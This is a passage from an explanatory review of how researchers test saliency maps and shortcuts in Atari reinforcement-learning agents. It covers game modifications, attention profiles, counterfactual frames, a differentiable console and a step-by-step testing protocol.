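Comparing agents with people is another way to check that a change is harmless. In the 2025 study, participants practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and the altered one for another 15. The analysis covered 128 of the 160 who finished, or eight or nine per game, though the main text also gives a figure of 134. People did better after the change in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

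The comparison favours people in several ways. They always played the altered version last, after the most practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights were fixed. They may also have known what to expect, since the sample instruction page for Freeway tells the player that all the cars are stopped. People also saw the games in colour, while the standard networks receive greyscale images, so turning an object red may make it fainter or harder to tell apart from something else for the networks. The human scores are good evidence that most of the changes don't make the games harder for people, but they can't show why an agent fails.

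Control changes, which alter something that shouldn't matter, help show what an agent depends on. In Breakout, turning all the bricks red alters a large part of the screen, but the PPO agents scored 413 afterwards, compared with 391 before. Turning the paddle and ball red alters far fewer pixels, but the agents' score fell to 4. The number of changed pixels therefore can't explain the drop, and the agents must depend on how the paddle or the ball looks.

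The effect of a control depends on the agent. With red bricks, i-DQN's score fell from 259 to 103. Beylier and colleagues change the bricks' colour to compare algorithms. Changing the paddle and the ball together leaves it unclear which one mattered. It would help to change colours separately and in every combination, as *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with five colours for the player and five for the bricks.

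Blüml and colleagues ran a similar control in Amidar, replacing the enemies with pigs. PPO agents' scores rose from 1,052 to 1,313, while IMPALA agents' scores fell slightly, from 1,215 to 1,122. This fits the earlier suspicion that some Amidar agents avoid enemies by timing and hardly need to see them, though these agents might also have recognised the pigs as enemies. The i-DQN agents' scores fell from 666 to 70, so they evidently depended on what the enemies looked like.

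The frozen paddle is the 2025 study's only change to Pong. The study therefore lacks the obvious control, which would be to change something unimportant, such as the score display, and leave both paddles alone.

Freezing the computer's paddle keeps the screen more familiar to the agent than hiding it does. Every object is still there, in a place where the agent has often seen it. The combination is only partly new, because a good Pong agent wins most of its points by sending the ball past the computer's paddle. It has therefore seen the two at different heights many times, though usually with the ball moving away from the agent. IMPALA's result also shows that the frozen scene doesn't disrupt every network.

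The evidence for the Pong shortcut is fairly strong. The decision tree suggested it, the correlation explains why it works, and freezing the computer's paddle causes the failure we would expect if the agent relied on it. For ordinary networks, though, the published scores can't show whether the agent moves its paddle to the height where the computer's paddle has stopped.

Tosch and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on an Amidar agent without its jump button. The agent failed only when the enemies left their usual loops, so the missing button can't fully explain the failure. The enemies also looked the same as before and stayed in the same passages, so an odd-looking screen is less likely to have caused the failure than in River Raid.

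### Where changing the game falls short

A researcher needs a guess about what the agent relies on before choosing what to change in the game. Agents had been playing Pong for more than a decade before anyone reported this shortcut, and the clue came from a decision tree. Trying every change isn't practical, because the console's 128 bytes of memory can be paired in 8,128 ways and each byte can take 256 values. Faster software shortens training and testing, but someone still has to work out what each drop in the score means. In JAXtari, a PPO agent can train on 100 million steps from pixels in about half an hour on one graphics processor, and testing the agents on all the modifications took about two hours of processor time.

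A single change can also alter several parts of a game. Removing the enemies from Seaquest removes most of what the submarine can shoot for points, so an agent that learned to score by shooting will get nothing even if it understands the rest of the game. The Bank Heist variation replaces two banks with police cars that constantly chase the player, which could make the game harder. An Asterix variation that swaps the hero for Obelix raises even a random player's score from 219 to 2,063, so it evidently affects more than the hero's appearance. Delfosse and colleagues accept in the JAXtari paper that some modifications change the aim of the game or the best way to play it. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, movement, rewards and difficulty separately.

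Freezing the computer's paddle in Pong may also make the computer easier to beat, because the paddle has to start from wherever it stopped after the agent returns the ball. That should raise the agent's score, which makes the observed fall more convincing. But the final score then depends on how well the computer plays as well as how well the agent defends. Comparing the agent's next few actions with and without the freeze would avoid most of this problem, because the two games would not yet have had time to diverge.

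An unchanged score doesn't prove that an agent ignores a feature. Suppose an agent normally steers by the computer's paddle but switches to the ball whenever the two disagree. Its score would stay the same when the paddle is frozen, even though it uses the paddle in nearly every frame of normal play. Changing each cue separately, and then both together, would reveal more.

If an agent has memory, repeating a change within one game creates another problem. After the paddle has frozen once, the agent's response to the next freeze may depend on what its recurrent layer stored during the first. The trials are then not independent, and the stored values may drift into a range that never occurred in training. The problem is milder for a DQN, because its input contains only four recent frames.

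One solution is to save the agent's stored values along with the game state and start every trial from that point, once with the change and once without it. Any difference between the two runs then comes from the change or from chance, and repeating each run with different random numbers shows how much comes from chance. But the restored values don't match the changed game. If the researcher moves the ball, the stored values still reflect its old position, and a small reaction could mean that they influence the agent more than the screen does. Letting the game run for a while before measuring gives the stored values time to update, but the two games can also diverge during that time.

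## Can the maps be made reliable enough to use?

Saliency maps would be more useful if they could predict how an agent will behave when the game changes. Beylier and colleagues provide the best evidence that they can, in a study released in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They reduced the maps of many agents to a few numbers, compared groups of agents, and then altered the games to check whether the numbers matched the agents' behavior.

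### From maps to profiles

Their attention profiles give each labelled object in a game, such as the ball or the bricks, a share of the agent's salience. The main version uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to map the most relevant neurons of the last hidden layer. The score of object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₖ(o, x)

where N is the number of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k in frame x, and Rₖ(o, x) is the total of that neuron's map over the object's pixels. Suppose a frame has two such neurons, with relevances of 3 and 1. If the ball gets 0.5 of the first neuron's map and 0.1 of the second's, it scores 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.6. Bricks that get 0.2 and 0.8 score 1.4. If these were the only labelled objects, the ball's share would be 53%.

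The positions of moving objects come from the console's memory. Beylier and colleagues took 50 frames from games played by trained and untrained A2C agents and used the same 50 for every agent at every stage of training.

The forerunner of this work is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six DQN agents on Breakout, saved each one at 200 stages of training, and ran every saved network on the same frames. The ball became salient first, then the paddle, and after about 40 to 50 stages, the tunnels the agents dug at the edges of the wall. The team took this as a sign that the agents were developing a strategy. But gradient maps of the same networks did not respond to the tunnel area, and the team did not test how an agent would act if a tunnel were moved or filled in.

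Beylier and colleagues use five safeguards against this kind of over-reading:

1. They add up salience by object, so that nobody has to judge the maps by eye.
2. They compare groups of agents on the same frames. A method that favours large or sharp-edged objects will favour them in every group, so it is less likely to create a difference between groups.
3. They pair the profiles with tests of behaviour.
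4. They follow the profile through training. The frames stay the same, so any change must come from the network's weights, and an edge detector would show no change at all.
5. They repeat the main results with other saliency methods.

### The brick-colour test

For Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, A2C, PPO and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of future reward instead of only its average. They then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. As a control, they changed the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels. They measured the effect as

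Δr = (r′ − r)/r

where r is the average reward in the normal game and r′ is the average in the altered one, each over ten games. A value of 0 means no change and −1 means that the agent scored nothing. The figures below are approximate:

| Algorithm | Score in the normal game | Salience on the bricks | Bricks recoloured | Score display and wall recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 | 60% | Δr close to −1 | No measurable effect |
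| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | Δr close to −1 | No measurable effect |
| A2C | 400 | 20% | Δr about 0 | No measurable effect |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | Δr about 0 | No measurable effect |

The strongest evidence for the profiles comes from the QR-DQN agents. They scored about as well as the A2C and PPO agents, so nobody could have told from the scores that they were fragile, but their profiles were clearly different from those of the other agents.

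The test also partly answers the objection that any unfamiliar screen might ruin an agent's play, because the A2C and PPO agents coped with the same strange bricks. Red bricks didn't hurt Blüml and colleagues' PPO agents either, but a red paddle and ball ruined their play, as a profile with little salience on the bricks would suggest. Beylier and colleagues did not recolour the ball or the paddle, so they did not test the opposite prediction, that A2C and PPO agents should fail when the objects they find salient are changed.

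They suspected that the difference between the algorithms came from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse during training. To check, they trained new agents with buffers holding between 100 and a million steps. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share of salience from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and they trained only three agents for each setting.

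This experiment is useful because it compares agents trained by the same algorithm. The buffer might affect salience on the bricks and fragility separately, so the experiment doesn't prove that high salience there makes an agent fragile. High salience could still be a useful warning sign of fragility.

### Two balls in Pong

Beylier and colleagues also wrote their own version of Pong with a second ball. In one variant, the second ball carried no reward. In another, the agent gained a point whenever it hit the second ball and lost one whenever it missed. The first ball always followed the usual scoring rules.

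After training, agents in the first variant had more salience on the first ball, and agents in the second variant had more on the second. The team then gave 20 trained agents of each kind 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. Both kinds most often went for the ball that was more salient in their profiles.

Anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted most of this without a map, since an agent that earns a point for every hit on the second ball has good reason to chase it. The first variant is more informative, because agents there still sometimes played the second ball even though it was worthless. This behavior could be expected from their profiles, which still had some salience on that ball, but not from the rewards.

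The test can't show how the agents tell the balls apart. One ball is white and the other yellow, but the agents see grey frames, where the balls' brightness values are about 236 and 226 out of 255. To check that colour wasn't responsible for the profiles, the team trained new agents with the colours swapped and got the same pattern. This shows that the rewards determine which ball becomes salient. It reveals little about what a trained agent looks for, and the swap hardly changes the grey image.

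The computer's paddle in this game always moves to the height of the first ball, so an agent could follow that ball by watching the paddle, as agents seem to do in ordinary Pong. The computer's paddle was one of the salient objects. Freezing it during the trials would have shown whether the agents were choosing a ball or following the paddle.

### How consistent the profiles are

To test whether profiles differ between algorithms, Beylier and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of profiles and ranked the distances. A statistic called ANOSIM R then compares the average rank of pairs from different groups with that of pairs from the same group:

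R = (r_between − r_within)/(M/2)

where M is the number of pairs. A value of 0 means that the groups overlap completely, and 1 means that every pair from different groups is further apart than any pair from the same group. With ten agents for each of the four algorithms, R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. In the two-ball game, with 50 agents of each kind, it was 0.97.

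All the p-values were 0.01, the smallest value that the team's 99 shuffles of the group labels could give, so the evidence is probably stronger than it looks. But a high R shows only that the groups' profiles differ. Even meaningless maps could pass this test, as with the scrambling test, so the behavioural tests matter more.

The main findings also held with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and the blur method. With all three, DQN and QR-DQN agents strongly preferred the bricks in Breakout. But the shares of salience depended on the method. For A2C and PPO agents, SmoothGrad put more salience on the bricks than the other methods did, which would make the gap between the algorithms look smaller. In the two-ball game, each of the three put more than 60% of its salience on the background, while LRP put more on the objects.

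The agreement also shows less than it seems to, because the team adapted the three methods to measure changes in the last hidden layer instead of in the network's output. The resulting maps don't depend on the output layer, so they can confirm that the network represents the bricks strongly, but not that its choice of action depends on them. The 2021 benchmark by Huber, Limmer and André found the same weakness in the original blur method.

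### What a profile can't tell

The successful prediction is about groups of agents and a very coarse feature. Agents with about 60% of their salience on the bricks failed when the bricks changed colour, and agents with about 20% didn't. Nobody knows whether a single agent at 40% would fail, or whether the same figures would predict failure in another game.

Someone also has to label the objects beforehand. The Breakout profile covers the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score, but not the wall, so it yielded no prediction for half of the control test. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that distances and speeds are hard to label, and in Pong the distance between the two paddles was what mattered.

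Salience on an object doesn't show which of its properties the agent uses. The bricks could matter for their colour, the pattern of gaps or how many are left. The recolouring test shows that their appearance matters, but an agent that only counted bricks might also fail if recolouring stopped it from recognising them.

Size matters too. The profile adds up salience over all of an object's pixels, so a large object can get a large share just by covering more of the screen. When the team doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, its share was already higher before training began. Lapuschkin and colleagues corrected for size with

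relative relevance = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object)

Suppose the bricks cover 15% of the frame and get 60% of the relevance, while the ball covers 0.1% and gets 10%. The bricks get six times as much total relevance as the ball, but their relative relevance (share of relevance divided by share of the frame) is 4, while the ball's is 100. Both measures are valid, so whether an agent attends "mostly" to one object depends on which is used. Comparing agents on the same frames avoids this problem because each object is the same size for every agent.

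Another problem with averaging over all frames equally is that the resulting profile mostly describes moments when the choice of action hardly matters. In the Breakout agents of Lapuschkin and colleagues, the Q-values of the four actions were almost equal most of the time and moved apart only when a falling ball came close enough to need a response. It might be better to make a second profile from only the frames in which the best action has a clearly higher Q-value than the others.

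### Does this overturn the earlier critique?

Atrey and colleagues concluded from their Amidar score experiment that salience doesn't determine behaviour, while Beylier and colleagues found that the two go together. These results are compatible because the Amidar experiment changed what was on the screen for a single network, while the Breakout experiment compared different networks on the same frames. Maps can be a poor guide to what one agent will do from moment to moment and still show which of several agents depends most on the bricks.

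The two teams agree that a map proves nothing about behaviour until someone changes the game, but they differ on what it is worth before that test. Atrey and colleagues treat an untested map as a source of ideas, with no reason to expect any particular idea to be right. The brick result suggests that a large difference between groups of agents does give some reason, at least in Breakout. It doesn't support claims about tunnelling or aiming, because a profile can't represent a plan.

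### Pictures of what would change the action

Another approach is to show how a frame would have to change for the agent to act differently. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) introduced a way to generate such altered frames for Atari. Olson, Khanna and colleagues developed and tested it in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). Given a frame in which the agent moves left, for example, the method tries to make a similar frame in which it would move right.

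One network compresses the frame into 16 numbers. A second network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. The 16 numbers then describe the scene but carry little information about the action. A third network, the generator, learns to rebuild the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. To get a changed frame, the researchers keep the 16 numbers and give the generator different probabilities. They find realistic probabilities by searching near the agent's current internal state for a state in which it would prefer the other action.

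Olson and colleagues tested the generated frames with two Space Invaders agents that had nearly the same average score. One of them couldn't see its own ship, because the researchers had masked that part of the screen. Thirty people watched videos of both agents, and 57% picked out the faulty one. After they had also seen generated frames with the changes highlighted, 90% picked it out, and the share who could say what the fault was rose from zero to 60%. Another 30 people saw real frames from the agent's past games instead of generated ones, and their success rate fell from 63% to 47%.

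The generated frames helped because the ship never moved in those made for the faulty agent. However, for this agent the team raised the setting that makes changes more visible, so they made the two sets of frames slightly differently. They also didn't test whether an ordinary saliency map, which should be dark on the ship, would have helped as much.

A more basic problem is that the pictures often don't make the agent take the intended action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed such frames back to the agents and found that the 2021 method produced the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time. Their method produced it 46% to 70% of the time. It treats the frames that lead to each action as a separate style of image and uses a network designed to convert one style into another, such as horses into zebras.

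Even these figures need some care, because the agents normally see four successive frames and the method generates only one. Huber and colleagues stacked four copies of that frame, so nothing moves in the input, and some changes of action could come from the missing motion rather than from the change in the picture.

They also tested whether their pictures helped people understand three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. Participants got a point for each agent whose most important object they identified. They averaged 0.8 out of 3 without generated frames, 1.18 with frames from the 2021 method and 1.65 with frames from the new method. But the pictures did not help them choose the right agent for a given task, and some participants complained about visual glitches.

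Generated frames share a weakness with blurring, because they change the picture but not the game. One frame that Olson and colleagues generated for Seaquest contains two submarines, which never happens in the game. The advantage of these frames over a heat map is that each one suggests a specific experiment. In an example from Huber and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man takes a detour on her way to a pill, and the generated frame shows that she would take the direct route if a ghost weren't there. A researcher could use a tool like HackAtari to remove the ghost from the game itself and see which way she goes.

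*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024), a method meant for automated driving, combines the two approaches by using a saliency map to guide where the generator changes the frame. This keeps the changes small, but if the map leaves out something important, the generated frame will probably leave it out too. Generated explanations are still uncommon, and according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied them to agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

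### A console with a known mechanism

All these methods are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for a trained network. In June 2026, Maier and colleagues offered a system for which the right answer is known, a software copy of the Atari console that is exact on 64 games and lets researchers compute gradients through the whole machine. The idea goes back to a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor of the type used in the Atari. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip works.

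Ordinary console code has no useful gradients because it consists of whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions. Maier and colleagues pair each hard decision with a smooth approximation and combine them as

output = soft + (hard − soft)

On the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel, and the output is exactly what the console would produce. When computing gradients, the program treats the bracket as a constant, so the gradient comes only from the smooth version. For example, a decision to jump to another part of the game's code has a hard value of 0 or 1. If the smooth version gives 0.82, the game still uses 1, but the gradient measures how the 0.82 would change if the input changed slightly.

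These gradients are stand-ins, since the real machine has none to compare them with. But researchers can compare what a map highlights with what the console's program does. In the Space Invaders joystick example, the smoothed gradient succeeded partly because the team already knew that the gradient broke down at the cannon's position and had added smoothing there. The team presents the example as a demonstration and has not yet ranked any saliency methods.

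The console's program is ground truth for how memory and joystick movements produce the picture, but not for how a trained agent turns the picture into an action. Maier and colleagues say they do not study a learned agent. Wrong answers about the console would be a reason to doubt a method elsewhere, but a method that gets the console right might still fail on a neural network, which works very differently from a short program with 128 bytes of memory.

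The console could still help with agents in one way. By the chain rule, an agent's sensitivity to a byte of the game's memory is

∂(logit)/∂(byte) = Σ ∂(logit)/∂(pixel) × ∂(pixel)/∂(byte), summed over all pixels

The result would be a saliency map over game variables, such as the height of a paddle, instead of pixels. Researchers could check the second factor against the console's program. The first factor would be an ordinary gradient map of the agent, open to the same doubts as any other gradient map.

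### Testing a claim, step by step

For now, the surest way to use a saliency map is to draw a claim from it that an experiment could contradict. For example, Greydanus and colleagues found that their Space Invaders agent's policy map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and they took this as evidence of aiming. An experiment could test that claim.

1. Write down what the map measures. Here it is the effect on the policy's logits of blurring a patch of the latest frame. It says nothing about earlier frames or about the value estimate.

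2. State the claim in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend. One alien is salient, so the agent has learned to pick out a target, and as a result it moves to where it can hit that alien. This predicts that without the alien, the next shot would go somewhere else.

3. List other explanations and choose frames that separate them. The agent might always shoot at the nearest alien, or always fire from the same few places. The useful frames are those in which the brightest alien isn't the nearest and isn't above one of the agent's usual firing positions. If such frames hardly exist, the map adds nothing to a simple rule. Choose the frames without looking at what the agent does next.

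4. Check the map. Make another one with a method that scores only the chosen action, such as SARFA, and see whether the same alien stands out. Then scramble the output layer and repeat the original map. If the alien is just as bright as before, its brightness doesn't depend on which actions the agent has learned to prefer.

5. Change the game. Save the game and the agent's memory at each chosen frame, then continue from that point in three ways: with nothing changed, with the bright alien's whole column removed, and with another column removed as a control. Removing only the bright alien would leave the one behind it in the line of fire. The control column should contain the same number of aliens and be about as far from the ship. Toybox includes an editable version of Space Invaders, although the agent would have to be trained or at least checked on it first.

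6. Measure what the agent does. The simplest measure is whether it fires its next shot up the bright alien's column. This agent has a recurrent layer that may still hold information about the removed aliens, so record the next few shots as well.

7. Repeat the test often enough. Taking one frame from each of 200 games keeps the trials independent. If 70% of the shots go up the column, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3 percentage points.

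8. Decide beforehand what each result would mean. The table gives some made-up results, as the share of next shots fired up the bright alien's column:

| Nothing changed | Bright column removed | Control column removed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 68% | The aliens in that column affect where the agent fires, as the claim predicts |
| 70% | 67% | 69% | The agent fires there anyway, so the claim fails |
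| 70% | 25% | 28% | Any missing column disrupts the agent, so the test doesn't settle the matter |

9. Claim only what the test supports. After the first result, a researcher could say that this agent's next shot depends on the column that the blur map highlights, in frames where the nearest alien is somewhere else. To say the same of A3C agents in general, the researcher would have to repeat the test on several agents trained from different random starting points.
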